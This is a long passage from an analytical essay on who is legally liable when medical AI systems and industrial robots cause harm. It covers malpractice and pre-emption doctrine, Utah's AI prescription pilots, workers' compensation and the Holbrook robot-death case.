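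The test works less well when the model is right and ordinary practice is wrong. Suppose a model recommends twice the usual dose because of something unusual in a patient's records. A doctor who gives the usual dose is fairly safe legally, even if the patient does worse, while one who follows the model has to defend the unusual dose if anything goes wrong. The law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that malpractice law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do.

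Ordinary practice can change, and Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) warns that courts could eventually treat a failure to adopt new tools as a harmful decision. But judges have had few chances to say how AI affects the standard of care, and the existing cases mostly concern older medical software.

As long as a doctor makes the treatment decision, the developer also benefits from the learned intermediary rule. The maker of a prescription drug or medical device normally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. If a developer tells doctors that its dosing model often errs for people with kidney disease, it doesn't also have to warn each patient. A vague notice that AI makes mistakes shouldn't be enough, because a doctor can't tell from it which doses to check.

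The rule covers only warnings, so a patient can still claim that the design was defective. It makes warning claims harder to win, because the patient must show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In a typical malpractice trial, jurors decide whether the doctor was careless. In an online experiment with 2,000 US adults, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) tested how AI advice affects that decision. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

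When the system recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care. Following unusual AI advice may therefore be less risky for doctors than Price and his colleagues feared.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows how many thought the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care.

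| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing, and only 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged the problem, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

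Participants viewed the radiologist clearly less favorably when an AI system had caught the problem that the radiologist missed. An AI system that had also missed it did little to help the radiologist, unless participants learned its error rates. Those rates made a large difference in the brain bleed case, but their effect in the cancer case was small enough to be due to chance.

Both experiments used short written stories, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and most claims settle before reaching a jury. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of verdicts. The comparison between groups is more useful because participants were randomly assigned, so the AI's finding probably caused the difference.

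Doctors who expect jurors to react this way have reason to practise defensively. Suppose an AI system flags 100 of 1,000 scans and only 10 of the flagged patients are ill. A radiologist who can recognise most of the false alarms may still order further tests for all 100, because wrongly disagreeing with the AI even once would look terrible in court. A hospital could also avoid the problem by not buying the system, even if it would catch bleeds that its radiologists miss.

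Lawyers and insurers also encourage clinicians to keep records for their own defence. Catherman (2025) reports that a claims executive advised clinicians to document everything they do, partly for this reason. A short note on why a doctor rejected an alarm helps the next doctor, but writing a paragraph to justify every routine disagreement mostly takes time away from patients. Courts could reduce the pressure to do so by making sure that jurors who hear about an AI alarm also hear how often such alarms are false.

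### When the machine adjusts the pump

Now suppose the agent raises a patient's dose too high while the doctor is treating someone else. Malpractice law still applies to the doctor's own decisions. The doctor may have been careless in putting this patient on automatic dosing, choosing the target range or ignoring an alarm. But if those decisions were sound, the doctor isn't liable for the overdose.

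The hospital has duties of its own. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost his leg after a doctor put it in a cast that was too tight. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, partly on evidence that its nurses had not checked the leg often enough. A hospital that lets an agent run its pumps could likewise be liable for choosing a poorly tested system, removing a dose limit or having too few nurses to answer the alarms. These duties would not make it liable for a hidden flaw that a careful hospital could not have found.

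The learned intermediary rule also loses its justification. Under section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a manufacturer must warn patients directly if it has reason to know that health-care providers won't be in a position to reduce the risk. Courts had already reached a similar result for mass vaccination. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine he received at a public clinic where no doctor assessed him individually. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to make sure people like him were warned.

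Warning the patient directly works for someone deciding whether to take a vaccine, but it is little use to an unconscious patient on a pump. The developer needs to warn someone who can act on the information, usually the hospital.

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a surgeon had removed Fred Taylor's prostate with the da Vinci surgical robot. It was the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague supervising. In its materials, Intuitive advised surgeons new to the robot to avoid obese patients, and Taylor was well above the suggested weight. He suffered serious complications and died four years later. The trial judge didn't tell the jury that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, and the jury found for the company.

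Washington's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that a manufacturer must warn the hospital that buys a device, even if it has already warned the surgeon. The surgeon needs the information to decide whether to operate on a particular patient, while the hospital needs it to decide which surgeons may use the robot and how much training they need.

The reasoning is stronger for an agent than for a surgical robot, because the hospital also decides what the agent may do without approval. A useful warning would give error rates for particular patient groups, the conditions under which the developer tested the agent and the limits the agent should not exceed. A hospital that receives a good warning and ignores it takes on much of the blame. Even a perfect warning doesn't excuse a developer that could have fixed the flaw at reasonable cost. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow *Taylor*.

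### What the FDA regulates

The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law excludes certain software that supports doctors' decisions. To qualify, the software must:

- not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment;
- display or analyse medical information;
- give recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient;
- let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

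In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on these conditions. It said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions generally remains a regulated device, since the doctor has no time to review its reasoning.

The exclusion fits advice that a doctor can evaluate. A program that suggests a blood thinner and shows the relevant guideline and kidney results may not need FDA review, but one that reads a scan or controls a pump does. Cases are harder when a system displays its reasons to a doctor who has no time to read them, because the FDA looks mainly at how the developer intends people to use the software.

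### Pre-emption

Federal law can override state law, an effect lawyers call pre-emption. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. A damages award can count as such a requirement because it penalises the maker for the device's design or warnings.

The effect of FDA review on state-law claims depends on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery after part of her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared that part because it was substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Such reviews took about 20 hours on average. The Supreme Court let her state-law claims proceed because the FDA had assessed the part's similarity to an older device and had not set safety requirements for its design.

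*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) was about a balloon catheter that burst during heart treatment. The FDA had given the catheter full approval, which involves weighing a device's risks and benefits in detail. These reviews took about 1,200 hours on average, and the maker could not make design changes that affected safety without the FDA's permission. The Court held that federal law barred the patient's claims. A patient can still sue over a fully approved device if the maker broke a federal requirement that matches a duty under state law.

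| Type of system | FDA treatment | State claims against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that a doctor can review | Often not a device | Available |
| Device cleared as similar to an existing one | Limited review | Mostly available (*Lohr*) |
| Fully approved device | Detailed review | Mostly barred (*Riegel*) |

The FDA has authorised nearly all AI-enabled devices without full approval, so the *Riegel* defence will not help most developers. But the defence can cover one system and not another that does similar work. In 2016 the FDA gave full approval to Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which automatically adjusts insulin for people with diabetes. In 2019 it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ, which does much the same, through a lighter route for new devices of moderate risk. Someone harmed by a design flaw would probably find it much easier to sue Tandem than Medtronic.

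Pre-emption makes some sense for a fixed design. Once the FDA has decided that a catheter's benefits justify its risks, pre-emption keeps juries in different states from reaching different conclusions. But it also removes the patient's compensation, and Congress provided no fund to replace it.

### When the model changes after clearance

The argument for pre-emption is weaker when a developer keeps changing the model. Suppose a developer learns that the model controlling its drug pump gives too much of the drug to patients with failing kidneys, causing $2 million of expected harm a year, and that retraining the model would cost $500,000. If the FDA only cleared the device, patients can sue, and the developer saves money by fixing it. If the FDA fully approved the device, the developer may owe nothing for the flawed design, in which case retraining saves it nothing in damages and may require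 another FDA submission.

Developers still face other pressures. Patients can sue a hospital for its own carelessness, and the hospital may demand a safer version of the system. The FDA can order a recall, and developers must report serious injuries to it. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the federal appeals court that covers California let a patient sue over a manufacturer's failure to make such reports, although other courts have rejected similar claims.

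Since late 2022, developers have been able to ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes what will change, how the developer will test each new version and what results each version must achieve. The developer can then retrain the model within those limits without a new submission.

If courts extended *Riegel* to every version made under such a plan, they could protect a developer from lawsuits over a model that no FDA reviewer had examined. A better rule would protect only the choices that the FDA reviewed. A jury should not be able to demand a lower maximum dose than the plan fixed, but a patient should be able to challenge the developer's choice of training data if the plan left that choice to the developer. A developer that skipped a required test would have no protection under either rule, because a patient who sued over the omission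 would be enforcing a federal requirement.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah lets companies test AI systems under agreements that temporarily waive some state rules. One agreement lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. The patient proves their identity, photographs the medicine's label and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The system then sends an approved renewal straight to the pharmacy. It can't prescribe a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug such as an opioid.

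These limits remove many dangers, but the list still includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The right dose can depend on the patient's kidney function, and a renewal that was safe last year may not be safe now. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider. Without that record, the system depends heavily on what the patient remembers to mention.

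The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces supervision in three stages. Doctors approve prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy, review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then check 5 to 10 per cent each month. The first stage seems to be stricter in practice, as Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to complete at least 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes before moving to the next stage.

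Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot that month. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the first stage, but it doesn't justify the later stages. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients.

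### Nolla's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the system chooses from a short list of topical treatments. The physical risks are much smaller than with blood thinners, but no doctor has already decided that the patient should have the medicine.

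Supervision again loosens in stages. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards until the 500th patient. After that, doctors review a sample of cases, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a doctor. The company describes a 10 per cent sample each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly sampling.

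Nolla can move to the next stage only if doctors agree with the system at least 95 per cent of the time, there have been no serious adverse events and the state approves. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so sampling can't begin before late December.

These conditions would catch a system that makes frequent mistakes but would miss one whose mistakes are rare and severe. If 500 patients have no serious reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 170. That may be acceptable for acne cream, whose dangers doctors already know well. For Doctronic, 1,250 patients without a serious injury would be consistent with a rate of about 1 in 400, which would be alarming for a blood thinner that millions of people take.

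It isn't clear how federal law treats either system. Nolla's app seems to fall outside the exclusion for decision-support software, both because it analyses images and because it prescribes for patients. In an ASCO AI in Oncology article, Gerke asked whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA permission, a requirement that a state can't waive. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewals pilot, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). That doesn't give the companies *Riegel*'s protection, because the FDA has approved neither system.

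### Who pays if a Utah prescription causes harm

Neither agreement sets out who is liable at each stage, so that depends on ordinary tort law. The table shows the most likely defendants.

| Stage | Renewals | Acne | Most likely defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves first | First 250 patients, or 250 renewals per drug class | First 100 patients | The doctor and the company |
| A doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient | The company, and the doctor for harm a prompt review would have prevented |
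| Doctors check a sample | 5–10% each month | A weekly or monthly sample | The company, and a doctor only in cases that reached one |

Suppose the system wrongly renews a blood thinner and a doctor who reviews the case a week later misses the error. The review comes too late to prevent a bleed on the third day, but the doctor's carelessness may contribute to one on the tenth. In the last stage, at least 90 per cent of renewals may have no reviewing doctor to sue.

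A doctor may still be named as the prescriber on Doctronic's renewals. The state has promised not to take licensing action against doctors for this alone, as long as they don't deal directly with the patient or another health-care provider. The promise doesn't protect them from malpractice claims, but a doctor who never saw the case could argue that there was no doctor-patient relationship and therefore no duty of care.

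In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, explains that courts have not decided whether a company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

The agreements preserve patients' right to sue. Doctronic's doesn't waive any legal remedy for people its system harms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, is somewhat narrower. It preserves claims for physical harm except as they relate to the rules the state waived, so a patient might be unable to argue that letting software prescribe without a licence was in itself careless. But it also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service, which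 could otherwise have removed much of the protection the state had preserved.

Doctronic's agreement sets no minimum level of insurance. It requires only that the company have the "financial resources" to use the technology responsibly, and Nolla's has the same general requirement. According to IT Brief UK, Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI. The company says this gives the system the same legal responsibility as a doctor, but an insurance policy can't create that responsibility by itself. Liability insurance generally pays only if the company is liable, so a patient who can't prove negligence or a defect may still get nothing.

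The amount of cover matters because renewals are cheap. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, gives the price as $4, so a single $5 million injury would equal the revenue from 1.25 million renewals. If Doctronic had to pay for all such injuries, it might stop renewing blood thinners and renew only safer medicines. That could be a good result, unless patients who can't get a doctor's appointment then stopped taking their blood thinners.

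Before either company reaches the sampling stage, Utah should require it to carry enough insurance to cover a serious injury. It could also require the companies to reimburse patients for small losses. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* notes that the state's AI law allows such agreements to include restitution, but Doctronic's doesn't provide for any.

### Which rule fits treatment by a machine?

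Four rules could apply to the patient whose pump gave ten times the right dose.

| Rule | What the patient has to prove, besides harm | Who has a reason to take care | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's malpractice | A careless decision by the doctor | The doctor | The doctor may have made no relevant mistake |
| Hospital negligence | Careless selection, limits or monitoring | The hospital | It misses flaws the hospital couldn't find |
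| Strict liability for the developer | A wrong dose by the agent | The developer | The developer may abandon risky but useful treatments |
| No-fault compensation | An injury that the scheme covers | Nobody, unless costs follow each company's record | It does little to prevent accidents |

Malpractice is the right rule when the doctor had the time and information to judge a recommendation. Extending it to the pump would make doctors liable for errors they couldn't prevent. They would probably respond by refusing automatic treatment or by insisting on approval prompts and clicking through them. The RISE Act's immunity for developers would have a similar effect if it covered machines that act.

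Hospital negligence covers decisions that only the hospital makes, such as how many nurses answer alarms. But it is too narrow on its own, because the hospital would owe the patient less for a machine's overdose than if a nurse had carelessly given the same dose. Courts or legislators could ask whether the dose would have been negligent if a nurse had given it. If so, they could make the hospital pay the patient first and then recover the developer's share.

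Strict liability for the developer would encourage careful training, which courts can't see, but it needs a sensible definition of harm. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 patients on a blood thinner bleed seriously even on the right dose, and a pump agent's errors raise the number to 31. If the developer had to pay for all 31 injuries, it would be paying for 30 that it didn't cause. If a better agent reduced the number to 25, its developer would still face 25 claims, despite preventing five injuries. The patient should therefore have to prove that the dose was wrong, given the information the agent had or should have checked, and that the wrong dose caused the bleeding.

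Denmark handles similar questions through a no-fault patient compensation system, which pays if an experienced specialist would have acted differently and avoided the injury. It also covers injuries from the failure of medical equipment, regardless of who was at fault. A US scheme like this would be especially useful for small injuries, such as a burn from an acne treatment. For serious injuries, the scheme should recover its costs from the hospital or developer.

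The best combination for the pump is therefore hospital liability to the patient, backed by strict liability for the developer when the agent chose the wrong dose. The hospital should bear the loss itself if it removed a limit or ignored an alarm. Congress would also have to stop pre-emption from blocking these claims over fully approved devices, at least when the developer changed the model after the FDA reviewed it.

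## Industrial settings: robots, controllers and workplace injury

A factory worker injured on the job usually can't sue their employer, even if the employer was careless. In nearly every US state, employees give up the right to sue their employer over accidents at work in return for guaranteed benefits. Most states also protect co-workers from such suits.

Suppose a model wrongly explains what a valve does, and an engineer who relies on it releases steam that burns a colleague. The colleague can't sue the plant's owner or, usually, the engineer. If the colleague sues the developer, the developer can cite *Winter* and argue that the engineer made the decision. The developer can still blame the operator if the model recommends a setting and the operator types it in, but not if the model writes the setting to the controller or moves a robot arm. When the model acts directly, the worker doesn't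 lose anyone they could realistically have sued, because the operator and the employer were never realistic defendants. The change from information to action therefore helps an injured worker more clearly than an injured patient.

Neighbours of an industrial site are in much the same position as patients. When a model opens a valve instead of a human operator, neighbours lose the chance to make the site's owner pay for an operator's mistake.

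### Workers' compensation

Most US states introduced workers' compensation in the 1910s. Employers pay for injuries at work, usually through an insurer, no matter who was at fault. Benefits cover medical treatment and typically about two-thirds of lost wages up to a maximum, but not pain and suffering. These benefits are the worker's "exclusive remedy" against the employer, which means the worker generally can't sue the employer over the injury. The exceptions are narrow. California, for example, lets workers sue an employer that knowingly removed the guard from a power press, but this exception generally doesn't cover robot arms.

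Companies other than the employer don't have this protection, so injured workers sue the robot's maker, the integrator that installed it or, increasingly, the developer of its AI model. But the employer often has the most control over safety, because it decides how fast the robot runs, who may go near it and how much training workers get.

Suppose a robot arm crushes a worker's hand. The worker loses $800,000 in medical costs and earnings, and a jury values the pain and suffering at $700,000. Workers' compensation pays $400,000. The jury assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the employer and 40 per cent to the integrator and the developer together. The table shows who ultimately bears the $1.5 million under three approaches.

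| Approach | Employer | Integrator and developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders pay everything, and the employer gets its benefits back out of the damages | $0 | $1.5 million | $0 |
| The same, but the employer contributes up to the amount of its benefits (Minnesota) | $400,000 | $1.1 million | $0 |
| Outsiders get credit for the benefits and pay only their own share of pain and suffering (California) | $400,000 | $680,000 | $420,000 |

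Under the first approach, the party with most of the fault pays nothing. Even under the other two, the employer has little incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose running the robot more slowly would cost the employer $30,000 a year in lost output and cut the annual chance of this injury from 6 per cent to 2 per cent. That would prevent $60,000 of expected harm but save the employer only $16,000 in benefits, so on these figures it would keep the robot at full speed.

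Employers have other reasons to be careful. An accident stops production, and insurers charge large employers more after a bad year, though a small firm's premium may hardly change. The economists Viscusi and Moore estimated around 1990 that US workplace death rates would be up to a third higher without workers' compensation. The system clearly improves safety, but employers still pay for much less than the full harm.

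Under the first approach, by contrast, the integrator pays for the employer's mistakes as well as its own. It may respond by adding expensive guards where better training would be cheaper, or by demanding an indemnity.

Germany also protects employers from most claims by their workers, but an employer that causes an accident through gross negligence has to repay the public accident insurer. American states could copy that rule without allowing lawsuits over every workplace accident.

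### The death of Wanda Holbrook

On 7 July 2015, a robot killed Wanda Holbrook, who maintained machinery at a plant in Ionia, Michigan, that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. The line ran on a conventional program rather than a learned model, but the lawsuit dealt with most of the questions that an AI-controlled line would raise. Jarbou (2021), the federal judge in the case, set out the facts in detail in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*.

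Holbrook worked for Ventra Ionia, an affiliate of the car-parts company Flex-N-Gate. Flex-N-Gate had bought the robots from FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer, and hired the Canadian integrator Prodomax to build assembly lines with them. Prodomax divided this line into zones, separated by walls that came partway down during production so that robots could pass parts across. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light. The robots inside stopped and the walls rose, while the other zones kept running.

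That day a robot in zone 150 reached over a lowered wall to collect a hitch from zone 140. The hitch was out of line, and the robot got stuck across the wall. Holbrook had to enter zone 140 to free it. The safety procedure was to leave zone 150 and enter zone 140 through its door, which would have shut that zone down. She climbed over the wall instead, so zone 140 still had power and the wall on its far side stayed down.

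After she moved the stuck robot, sensors in zone 140 apparently registered a fixture as empty, which could happen if a part shifted by four millimetres. A robot from zone 130 then reached in to deliver another hitch and crushed her head against the hitch already there.

Within hours, the line had a new program that stopped all the zones involved whenever anyone opened one door. The change meant that every jam would halt much more of the line.

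Her husband, William Holbrook, sued FANUC, Nachi Robotic Systems, Lincoln Electric, Flex-N-Gate and Prodomax, according to Food Manufacturing. Ventra was not a defendant. Safety regulators fined it $7,000 for not using lockout, a procedure that keeps machinery from restarting during repairs. According to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, one robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines was involved. FANUC left by agreement in 2021, and the remaining defendants were the integrator and the company that had ordered the line.

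In the chatbot cases, the defendants argue that software isn't a product. Here Prodomax and Flex-N-Gate argued that the program was a product so that Michigan's product liability statute would apply, which replaces ordinary negligence claims and caps damages for pain and suffering. William Holbrook argued that programming was a service. Jarbou agreed with the companies because Michigan's definition of a product includes "any and all component parts", and the robots could not have worked as a line without the program. She added that the program was in any case part of the line's design, even though Prodomax wrote it at the plant after installing the machines.

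The court rejected every claim against Flex-N-Gate, the negligence claim because the program was a product and the product claims because Flex-N-Gate had neither made nor sold it. A company that orders an automated line for an affiliate's plant could therefore avoid both kinds of liability in Michigan, however much it influenced the specification.

But Jarbou rejected Prodomax's argument that Holbrook had misused the line. Under the statute, misuse protects a manufacturer only if it wasn't reasonably foreseeable. Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were meant to stop people from crossing between zones. The lowered wall was only 37 inches above a platform beside it. Jarbou held that the company had foreseen exactly what Holbrook did, and she let the product claims against it continue. She left open whether the line was already as safe as anyone could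 reasonably expect.

The law firm Faegre Drinker suggested in *Software Liability* (2022) that the decision may be an outlier, because most courts have found that software isn't a product. That reasoning applies much better to standalone software than to a program that moves robots.

William Holbrook's main complaint was about the rules for stopping the robots when someone came in, and a learned model would have made little difference to it. Those rules can sit in an ordinary program outside the model, like a pump's dose limit. If the sensors had been a learned vision system that mistook a person for an empty space, he would have needed evidence of how often it made that mistake.

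### Suits over newer robots

In 2025 Peter Hinterdobler, a former robotics technician at Tesla, sued Tesla and FANUC for $51 million. According to Manufacturing Dive, he was helping take apart a FANUC robot at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, in 2023 when its arm suddenly swung out and knocked him unconscious. He says the arm struck him with the force of an 8,000-pound counterweight. Tesla asked the court to dismiss his claim against it, arguing that workers' compensation was his exclusive remedy. FANUC has no equivalent defence, but it can point out that Tesla had moved the robot to an area that the complaint describes as unsuitable.

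Regulators only partly replace lawsuits against employers. Fortune (2023) reported that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, inspected Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, just once in 2021 and once in 2022. The article followed an earlier report that a robot had injured a worker there.

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the US robot maker Figure AI, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, days after he warned executives about the safety of its humanoid robots (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says that one robot malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door (VnExpress, *Engineer says he was fired*), and that he advised against shortening the safety plan the company had shown to investors. These are one side's allegations,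 but if a Figure robot later hurt someone, lawyers would ask for his warnings as evidence of what the company knew.

Tesla and other companies that build robots for their own factories could be both manufacturer and employer. California lets workers sue their employer over a product the employer made only if the employer sold or leased it to an outsider, who then supplied it for the worker's use. A company that tests humanoids on its own staff therefore faces less liability than one that sells them, even though early models are probably more dangerous.

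### Parts, expert users and altered machines

Outsiders have several defences that suit factories well, because employers buy parts from many suppliers, employ specialists and modify what they buy.

Under the component parts rule, in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a supplier of a sound part isn't liable just because someone else designed the finished product badly. The supplier is liable if the part was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), a metalworking company had built a tank for a coffee plant from another firm's plans. The tank arrived without safety devices and later burned a worker. New Jersey's highest court held that the company wasn't liable, because other companies had designed the system and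 were responsible for adding the devices.

Under the rule, suppliers don't have to study every machine that might contain their parts. A developer of a general-purpose model can make the same argument. Google DeepMind's page *Gemini Robotics* describes its robot model as "The intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". The company can't inspect every factory where such a robot might work.

But unlike a tank or a motor, a model also chooses the robot's movements. If the model swings the arm into an aisle for no reason, the part itself has failed and the rule doesn't protect its developer. If the model moves the arm correctly but hits someone because the integrator left out a sensor, the model was sound and the rule should protect its developer. A useful test is whether the movement would have been wrong with nobody nearby. When the model is meant to detect people, a court should also ask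 whether it detected the person who was hit.

The developer's role in adapting the model also matters. A company that retrains its model for weeks on one customer's task has taken a substantial part in integration, unlike one that sells access to a standard model and never sees the robot. The EU's new product liability rules draw a similar distinction. The maker of a defective component, including software, is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished machine, but it has a defence if the defect came from the machine's design or the manufacturer's instructions.

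The sophisticated user defence applies to claims that a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician said that gas from heated refrigerant had damaged his lungs. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer didn't have to warn him about a danger that people with his training knew or should have known about. Robot technicians likewise know that an arm can crush them, but they don't know that a particular model often fails to recognise a kneeling person unless its developer tells them. The defence is therefore much weaker when a flaw appears only in the developer's tests.

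Selling to an expert company does not by itself satisfy a supplier's duty to warn users. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that the supplier must also show that it actually and reasonably relied on its customer to pass on the warning.

Manufacturers can also argue that somebody altered the machine after sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the design, even though the manufacturer knew the employer altered its machines. The court softened this rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder that was missing its guard because someone had removed it. It held that a manufacturer that can foresee such a change may have to warn people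 about it.

A plant that disables a robot's camera to speed up production is much like the employer in *Robinson*. Fine-tuning a model is different if the developer sold it for customers to fine-tune. In that case, the developer should have tested whether ordinary fine-tuning makes the robot less careful around people, or told customers to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning.

Connected robots also give suppliers more warning of faults than older machines did. In January 2026, the Michigan Court of Appeals let a claim over a collapsed e-bike fork continue because the seller had received earlier complaints about damaged forks and may not have taken reasonable care to warn buyers (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2026). A developer that receives daily near-miss records from 50 factories would find it hard to deny knowing about a fault.

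### Machinery rules and robot standards

Safety rules affect liability mainly by giving courts a benchmark. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules about lockout and machine guards. Those rules bind employers, whom workers can't normally sue, but a worker suing someone else can still cite them as evidence of what a safe workplace required. The federal workplace safety statute also preserves workers' rights under state law, so OSHA's rules don't give a robot maker the pre-emption defence that *Riegel* gives makers of fully approved medical devices.

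A claimant's case can suffer when no regulation requires the safety feature they say was missing. In a Michigan case about a driver who got out of a car left in drive, the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* reports that the claimant's expert proposed an automatic parking brake. No regulation required one, and few cars of that year had it. The court found no evidence that the design was defective. A court could easily reach the same conclusion when a new kind of robot injures someone.

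The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, fills part of this gap. The 2025 edition has one part for robot manufacturers and another for integrators, and it includes guidance on robots that share space with people, such as limits on how hard they may press or strike someone. US industry has adopted a version of it. The standard is voluntary, but both sides in a lawsuit can use it as evidence of reasonable design. It suits humanoids poorly because cutting the power, which makes an ordinary robot arm safe, may cause a robot that has to balance to fall on someone nearby. ISO has been developing a separate standard for such robots.

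The EU goes further with its Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component. If a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", an independent body must assess it before sale, whereas manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover dangers that could foreseeably develop as the system changes.

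Whether this requirement applies depends on what the model does. It could cover a learned vision system that stops the arm when a person comes near. It wouldn't cover a model that only picks up brackets while a conventional controller handles the emergency stop, although the wrong movement could come from either. It is also arguable whether a model that never changes after sale is "self-evolving". A manufacturer would have reason to say it isn't, because that would avoid the outside assessment.

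Other parts of the Regulation apply more directly to autonomous machinery, whose control system must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machinery at any time. Manufacturers must also enable software-based safety systems to record data on safety decisions and keep the data for a year. These records are meant for regulators, but an injured worker could ask a court to order their disclosure under the EU's new product liability rules.

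The two sets of rules work well together because a breach of the Regulation can trigger the presumption that a machine was defective. If a robot arm left its permitted space and hit a worker, the worker could prove the breach from the arm's position, without explaining why the model moved it there.

### What a 96 per cent success rate measures

Google DeepMind announced a new robot model on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the US robot maker Apptronik, Apollo 2 humanoids picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. One model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96 per cent of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades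 Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), which describes the project as a proof of concept.

That result is impressive for a humanoid on a real production line, but we can learn almost nothing about injuries from it. A robot that puts a bracket in the right container has succeeded at its task even if its elbow hits a passing worker, and one that drops the bracket has failed even if nobody is hurt. When Figure AI live-streamed its humanoids sorting more than 10,000 packages, they sometimes paused because of errors, but nobody reported any harm (OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* (2026)).

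Task failures can still lead to accidents indirectly. If a robot makes 1,000 picks in a shift and fails at 4 per cent of them, somebody may have to sort out 40 mistakes. Holbrook died while dealing with one failed pick. More failures bring people within the robot's reach more often, so a court should look at what happens after a failure as well as the number of failures.

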